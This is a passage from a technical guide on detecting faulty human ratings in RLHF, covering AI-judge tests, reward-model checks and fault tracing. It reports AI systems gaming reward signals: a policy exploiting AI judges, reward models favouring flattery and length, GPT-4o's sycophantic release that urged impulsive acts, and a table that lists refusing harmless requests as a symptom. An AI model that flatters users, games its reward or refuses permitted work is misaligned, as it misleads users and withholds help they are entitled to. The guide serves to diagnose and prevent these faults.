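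A critique should contain something the rater can check, such as a quoted sentence or an input that makes a program fail. To test whether critiques help, the developer can show raters responses whose correctness it already knows, half of them with critiques, and count the wrong responses they approve and the right ones they reject. The test should include subtle, misleading errors, because Wen and colleagues point out that most research on assisting raters hasn't tested methods on them.

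Splitting the task also makes checking easier, as it did when OpenAI's raters judged summaries of novels one passage at a time. Suppose an answer makes ten factual claims, each with a 2% chance of being false. About 18% of such answers contain an error, which the rater usually has to find among nine true claims. In 2023, asking raters one general question about accuracy didn't solve this. Checking each claim against a source would take 20 minutes per answer at two minutes per claim, so a developer would probably do it only for high-stakes topics or a random sample.

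Checking each claim separately catches invented statistics but not bad reasoning. Some of the trained model's arguments relied on selective quotation or a subtle causal fallacy, so the conclusion could be wrong even if every quotation was accurate. Someone also has to judge whether the verified claims support the answer.

### Replacing raters with an AI judge

If people need this much help, a developer may prefer to have a language model do the rating. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to decide whether that is justified. It needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items that they have all judged:

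1. Set one rater aside. On each item, measure how well that rater's answer matches the remaining raters' answers, and do the same for the AI's answer.
2. Count how often the AI matches the others at least as well as the rater does, and how often the rater matches them at least as well as the AI does.
3. Subtract an allowance from the rater's share, because human ratings cost more. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
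4. Test whether the AI's share is significantly higher than what remains. If it is, the AI has beaten that rater.
5. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The AI passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose three crowd workers have judged 100 comparisons. The AI matches the second and third workers better than the first worker does on 22 comparisons, the first worker matches them better on 18, and the AI and the first worker tie on 60. Counting ties for both, the AI scores 82% and the first worker 78%, or 68% after the 10-point allowance. The AI's 14-point lead is about 2.2 times its standard error, which is normally enough to win.

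The allowance needs to be set carefully because it can let an AI replace an expert who is measurably better. With 200 items and the allowance of 0.2 suggested for experts, an AI with a share of 75% could beat an expert with 85%. This is most likely to happen in the fields where developers hire experts because mistakes are serious.

Six models took the test on ten datasets in 2025. On each of nine datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. None passed on MT-Bench, where experts compare conversations with chatbots, the task most like RLHF.

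A successor test, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), covers newer models and doesn't require the same people to judge every item. It repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the AI's and checks whether agreement falls by more than a small allowance. With a standard prompt, AI judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%), and with the best prompt for each, they passed in 95 (47%). On MultiPref, the dataset of disputed comparisons discussed earlier, replacing a human rating with one from Gemini 3.1 Pro raised chance-corrected agreement from 0.28 to 0.33, while using one from GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.24. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement between people is at least 0.2, and most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs were below that.

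Both tests measure whether an AI agrees with people, so neither can detect a mistake that people share. In the original test, the ideal AI judge always gives the majority answer. If most raters approve confident errors, a judge that also approves them will pass, and one that catches them may fail. The human answers in the test should therefore come from people who had enough time and good sources, even if ordinary raters work under tighter limits.

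AI judges did worse than people on the judgments that experts find hardest. Claude Fable 5, the best model in the August 2026 results for *TASTE*, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The results cover only 92 comparisons, so each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, and even 60% is hard to distinguish from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models at other tasks but scored close to 50%, so being good at research engineering evidently doesn't make a model a good judge of research ideas.

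A policy can also learn to exploit an AI judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against AI judges whose rubrics emphasized values such as empathy and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the rubrics played those values down. The researchers selected these values as likely to cause trouble, but a well-meaning developer could easily write them into a rubric.

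Even when an AI judge does most of the rating, people can still be useful by checking what it approves. *UQ* (2025) collected questions that nobody had answered and used an AI validator to screen models' attempts. On the hardest subset, the validator approved four answers. Experts could check three of them, and all three were wrong. When right answers are rare, even a fairly strict judge can approve mostly wrong ones. If 1% of the answers are right, and the judge approves 90% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones, only about 15% of the answers it approves will be right.

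## Checking the trained model for faults in the ratings

Some bad ratings will get past every check on the raters, so the developer also has to look for their effects in the trained models. The developer can start after training the reward model and before training the policy against it. Faults are easiest to fix then, because reinforcement learning tends to amplify them.

### Testing the reward model against experts

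The basic test uses several hundred comparisons that experts have judged and that the reward model didn't see in training. The developer counts how often the reward model gives the higher score to the response the experts chose. Experts also make mistakes, and these limit the score. If a share ε of the test labels are wrong, and the reward model's mistakes are unrelated to the experts', a model that is right with probability a will have

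measured accuracy = a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε

A perfect model has a = 1, so it scores 1 − ε. If 20% of the labels are wrong, it scores 80%, because it disagrees with every wrong label.

| True accuracy | Measured with 5% wrong labels | Measured with 20% wrong labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 95% | 80% |
| 90% | 86% | 74% |
| 75% | 72.5% | 65% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

ε can be estimated from how often the experts agree with each other. If they agree on 68% of items, ε is about 20%. A reward model that also scores 68% is therefore as accurate as another expert, and its score could still rise to 80%.

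A score above the ceiling may mean that the model has seen the test items or learned the experts' own mistakes. *TASTE: A Designer-Annotated Multi-Dimensional Preference Dataset for AI-Generated Graphic Design* (2026) treats any model accuracy above 78% on its own data as suspect. Its raters matched the majority of their five-person panel 74.1% of the time on average.

Experts should also recheck the items that good models get wrong, because wrong labels will be most common there. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) did this for RewardBench, a public test of reward models. Three annotators judged each of the 50 items that ten top models most often missed. Their majority agreed with the official answer 98% of the time, so the labels were almost always right and the models wrong.

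*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a newer, harder test. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. It also includes questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A good reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally, and both well above a wrong answer. The best model in the paper scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on prompts with precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter.

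The reward model that scores highest on a public test may still be the wrong choice. Malik and colleagues found that policies could turn out much worse when the reward model came from a different model family than the policy. Razin and colleagues point out that a reward model's accuracy on other models' responses can be misleading, because during training it scores only the current policy's responses. At least half of the expert-judged items should therefore be the policy's own responses to the prompts it will train on.

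### Why accuracy isn't enough

Randomly swapping labels shrinks the gap between two responses' rewards well before it changes which response scores higher, so a reward model trained on badly damaged data can still have high accuracy. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained two small reward models on the results. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average reward gap halved at 16% swapped labels for one model and 33% for the other. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) made half of its training labels arbitrary, and accuracy on RewardBench fell only from 84.3% to 75.7%.

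A developer can compare the average gap with that of an earlier, trusted reward model, provided both have the same design and training settings. The correlation between reward and response length is also worth recording. In Wu's experiment, it was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 with half of them swapped, so a model that had learned nothing about quality still tended to give longer responses higher rewards.

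The reward model's own scores are no use for detecting faults in the ratings. Wu had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 responses. The model trained with half the labels swapped did no better than random choice, as judged by the model trained on the original labels. Yet the score it gave its own top pick kept rising as the number of responses grew. This would happen even if the scores were random numbers, because the highest of 64 is usually higher than the highest of eight.

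Someone should also read a sample of the training comparisons. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, contained a scoring bug, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. According to Wu, people found the bug only by manual inspection, months after the release.

### Pairs that reveal shortcuts

A reward model can do well on ordinary comparisons by rewarding features that usually accompany quality. To check for this, the developer tests it on pairs of responses that differ in only one feature. Two answers might contain the same facts, but one has twice as many words. One summary might copy two sentences from the source while the other paraphrases them accurately. Other pairs might differ only in tone or in whether the response agrees with the user.

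Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built pairs of responses that differed in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. A language model rewrote a response to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that both would contain any side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

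Four reward models disagreed with the human majority on an average of 39.4% of response pairs, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon and vagueness. The models preferred lists 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, so the models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. The models chose flattering responses about as often as people did, but often in different pairs, and disagreed with them on about 40%. A developer therefore has to compare the models' choices with people's pair by pair, rather than comparing only overall rates. If the raters may rely on the same surface features as the model, experts should supply the human judgments.

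The size of the reward gap also matters, because even a small gap can produce a strong tendency in the policy when the penalty is weak.

Fixing one shortcut can make another worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models with extra comparisons in which the rejected response had the exaggerated feature. The models' average rate of disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, but the rate rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting for length is most likely to push a model towards flattery and confident wording. It also cites work in which such corrections more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people had good reason to prefer the longer answer. After any fix, the developer should repeat all the shortcut tests, including some pairs in which the longer response is better.

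### SEAL: what the reward model rewards and where it resists

Pairs like these only test for shortcuts that someone has thought of. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, take a broader approach and estimate the effect of many features at once. They applied it to an open reward model and the 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF:

1. GPT-4 Turbo marked whether each text had each of 19 features. Two were the intended ones, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were ones the model might reward by accident.
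2. A regression estimated how many points each feature adds to the reward when the others stay the same. The researchers call this the feature imprint.
3. They counted how often the reward model scored the rejected response higher, which they call alignment resistance.

An earlier version of the model, which hadn't trained on HH-RLHF, scored a harmless text 0.85 points lower than a harmful one with otherwise the same features. After training, the model scored the harmless text 2.09 points higher, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

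The reward model matched the raters on 74% of comparisons, up from 57%, and resisted on the other 26%:

| Reward model's score before → after training | Share of comparisons | GPT-4 Turbo sided with the rater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With the rater → with the rater | 48% | 86% |
| Against → with | 26% | 74% |
| Against → against | 18% | 34% |
| With → against | 8% | 47% |

The last column must leave out the 73% of comparisons in which GPT-4 Turbo saw no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness.

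A perfect reward model would resist every flipped label, and nearly 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF may be flipped, so resistance of 26% may not be a serious failure. GPT-4 Turbo also tended to disagree with the rater where the reward model did, which suggests that some of those labels are wrong, although two language models can share a bias. Experts would have to judge a sample of the resisted comparisons to determine whether the raters or the reward model was wrong.

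The researchers also had a language model rewrite 1% of the comparisons in a different style while keeping the meaning. A reward model that scored only substance would have kept the same rankings, but this one's agreement with the raters fell by three points. Changes in how positive a text sounded were the only significant predictor of new mismatches.

### Letting people stop the run

A good reward model is no protection if the training code misuses it. In 2019, OpenAI was training GPT-2 to continue stories in a positive tone when a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. A reversed reward usually produces gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The explanation is probably that the first reversal applied to the whole objective and the second canceled it for the penalty:

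| | What the policy maximizes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended | reward − τ × divergence | Positive, fluent text |
| Whole objective reversed | −reward + τ × divergence | Gibberish |
| Penalty also reversed | −reward − τ × divergence | Fluent text that raters would score lowest |

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) describes a training run in which a bug flipped the sign of the reward, so the policy was trained to write text that raters would score poorly. The instructions told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the policy quickly learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

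Raters were judging fresh samples while the model trained, so they were in a good position to notice faults, but they had no way to stop the run. OpenAI suggested copying Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line.

Two automatic checks could also have caught the bug. Before the run, the developer can pass a few good and terrible responses through the actual training code and confirm that the good ones receive higher final rewards. During the run, raters can compare 100 of the current model's responses with the starting model's, and the run can pause if they prefer the current model's response in fewer than 40 comparisons. If the two models were equally good, this would happen less than 2% of the time. A developer that collects all its ratings before training would still need raters during the run for this check.

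Raters won't notice every fault. Wu asked 50 people to justify choices they had just made, but sometimes showed them the response they had rejected and said it was the one they had chosen. The participants missed 91% of these swaps. If a rating interface mixed up the two responses, raters might well fail to report it, so the developer should enter some known choices and check that the system records them correctly.

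### Independent checks after training

People who didn't supply the training data should rate the finished policy, or the test may only confirm that the policy has learned its raters' habits. But new raters may take the same shortcuts if they work under the same instructions and time limits. It also helps to measure something that training didn't reward. In 2019, raters liked a model's summaries, but a simple count showed that the model was copying sentences from the source text.

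In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that had passed its formal tests, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

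OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares them with the rest. But such tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal OpenAI had just added to training. Its release process did not include a test for sycophancy.

Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI decided that the positive user data outweighed the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision. The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. The rollback started on Monday and took about 24 hours.

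OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, OpenAI had also promised to give long-term user satisfaction more weight.

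The cause is only partly known. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably amplified the shift, since it sometimes favors agreeable answers. Neither account gives the signals' weights or reports retraining the model with one of the changes left out, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs data contributed.

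Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, state the cause more firmly. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and report that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Their account of the warnings also differs from OpenAI's, which was that testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that the version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, so the April changes can't be the whole explanation.

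### Tracing a fault to its source

OpenAI traced a later fault, its models' tendency to mention goblins and gremlins in metaphors, much more precisely. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The researchers then compared responses to the same task with and without the creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to responses with the creatures. The mentions also spread to responses without that personality, partly because developers reused the model's outputs as training data. OpenAI doesn't say whether human ratings were behind the reward signal, but the same comparison would work on a reward model trained on them.

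A developer can trace a fault to individual ratings with influence functions, which estimate how the reward model would change if one comparison counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, built a test set in which the better response was always concise, then looked for the training comparisons that most worsened performance on it. People who checked the 100 worst in Anthropic's helpfulness data judged 47 to be mislabeled, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. They judged 38 of the remaining 53 correct and 15 ties, so a developer should have people recheck flagged comparisons before changing them. In experiments with artificial errors, a test set of 50 items was enough to find biased ratings.

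If the flagged comparisons come mostly from one batch or supplier, the developer can retrain the reward model without that data. Suppose four suppliers each provide 10,000 comparisons, and the reward model prefers padded answers in 62% of test pairs. Leaving out supplier B lowers the figure to 48%, while leaving out any other supplier gives 60% to 64%, so supplier B is the likely source. The developer should also leave out 10,000 random comparisons a few times to see how much the result changes from having less data. Supplier B's raters may have been careful but had prompts that needed longer answers, so experts should judge some of their comparisons before anyone blames them. If all four suppliers share the fault, leaving out one at a time may change very little.

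| Symptom | Likely fault in the ratings | Test that separates it from other causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model scores about 50% on expert-judged items | Widespread guessing | Have experts judge 100 training comparisons; if the labels are good, suspect the training |
| Reward model scores far below 50% | Someone recorded the choices the wrong way round | Enter known choices and check what the system stores |
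| Good accuracy on public tests, poor accuracy on the policy's responses | Raters saw only other models' responses | Add ratings of the policy's own responses and retrain |
| Answers become long or full of lists | Raters skimmed and judged by appearance | Ask experts and raters to judge pairs that differ only in length or format; if both prefer the plain version, suspect the reward model |
| Summaries copy the source | Instructions didn't mention copying, or raters hurried | Compare ratings made with a rule on copying, with more time, and with both |
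| The model flatters users | User votes or raters reward agreement | Retrain without user votes, then without each other change |
| Confident false claims increase | Raters couldn't check facts | Have raters judge the same items again with sources and enough time |
| The model refuses harmless requests | Raters misread the safety rule | Have experts judge the borderline comparisons again and retrain on their labels |
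| A fault appears in one subject or style | One batch or supplier | Retrain without it, and without a random batch of the same size |
| Reward rises while people like the responses less | Possibly none | Check early versions: a decline from the start suggests a reversed reward, and a rise followed by a decline suggests too much training against the reward model |
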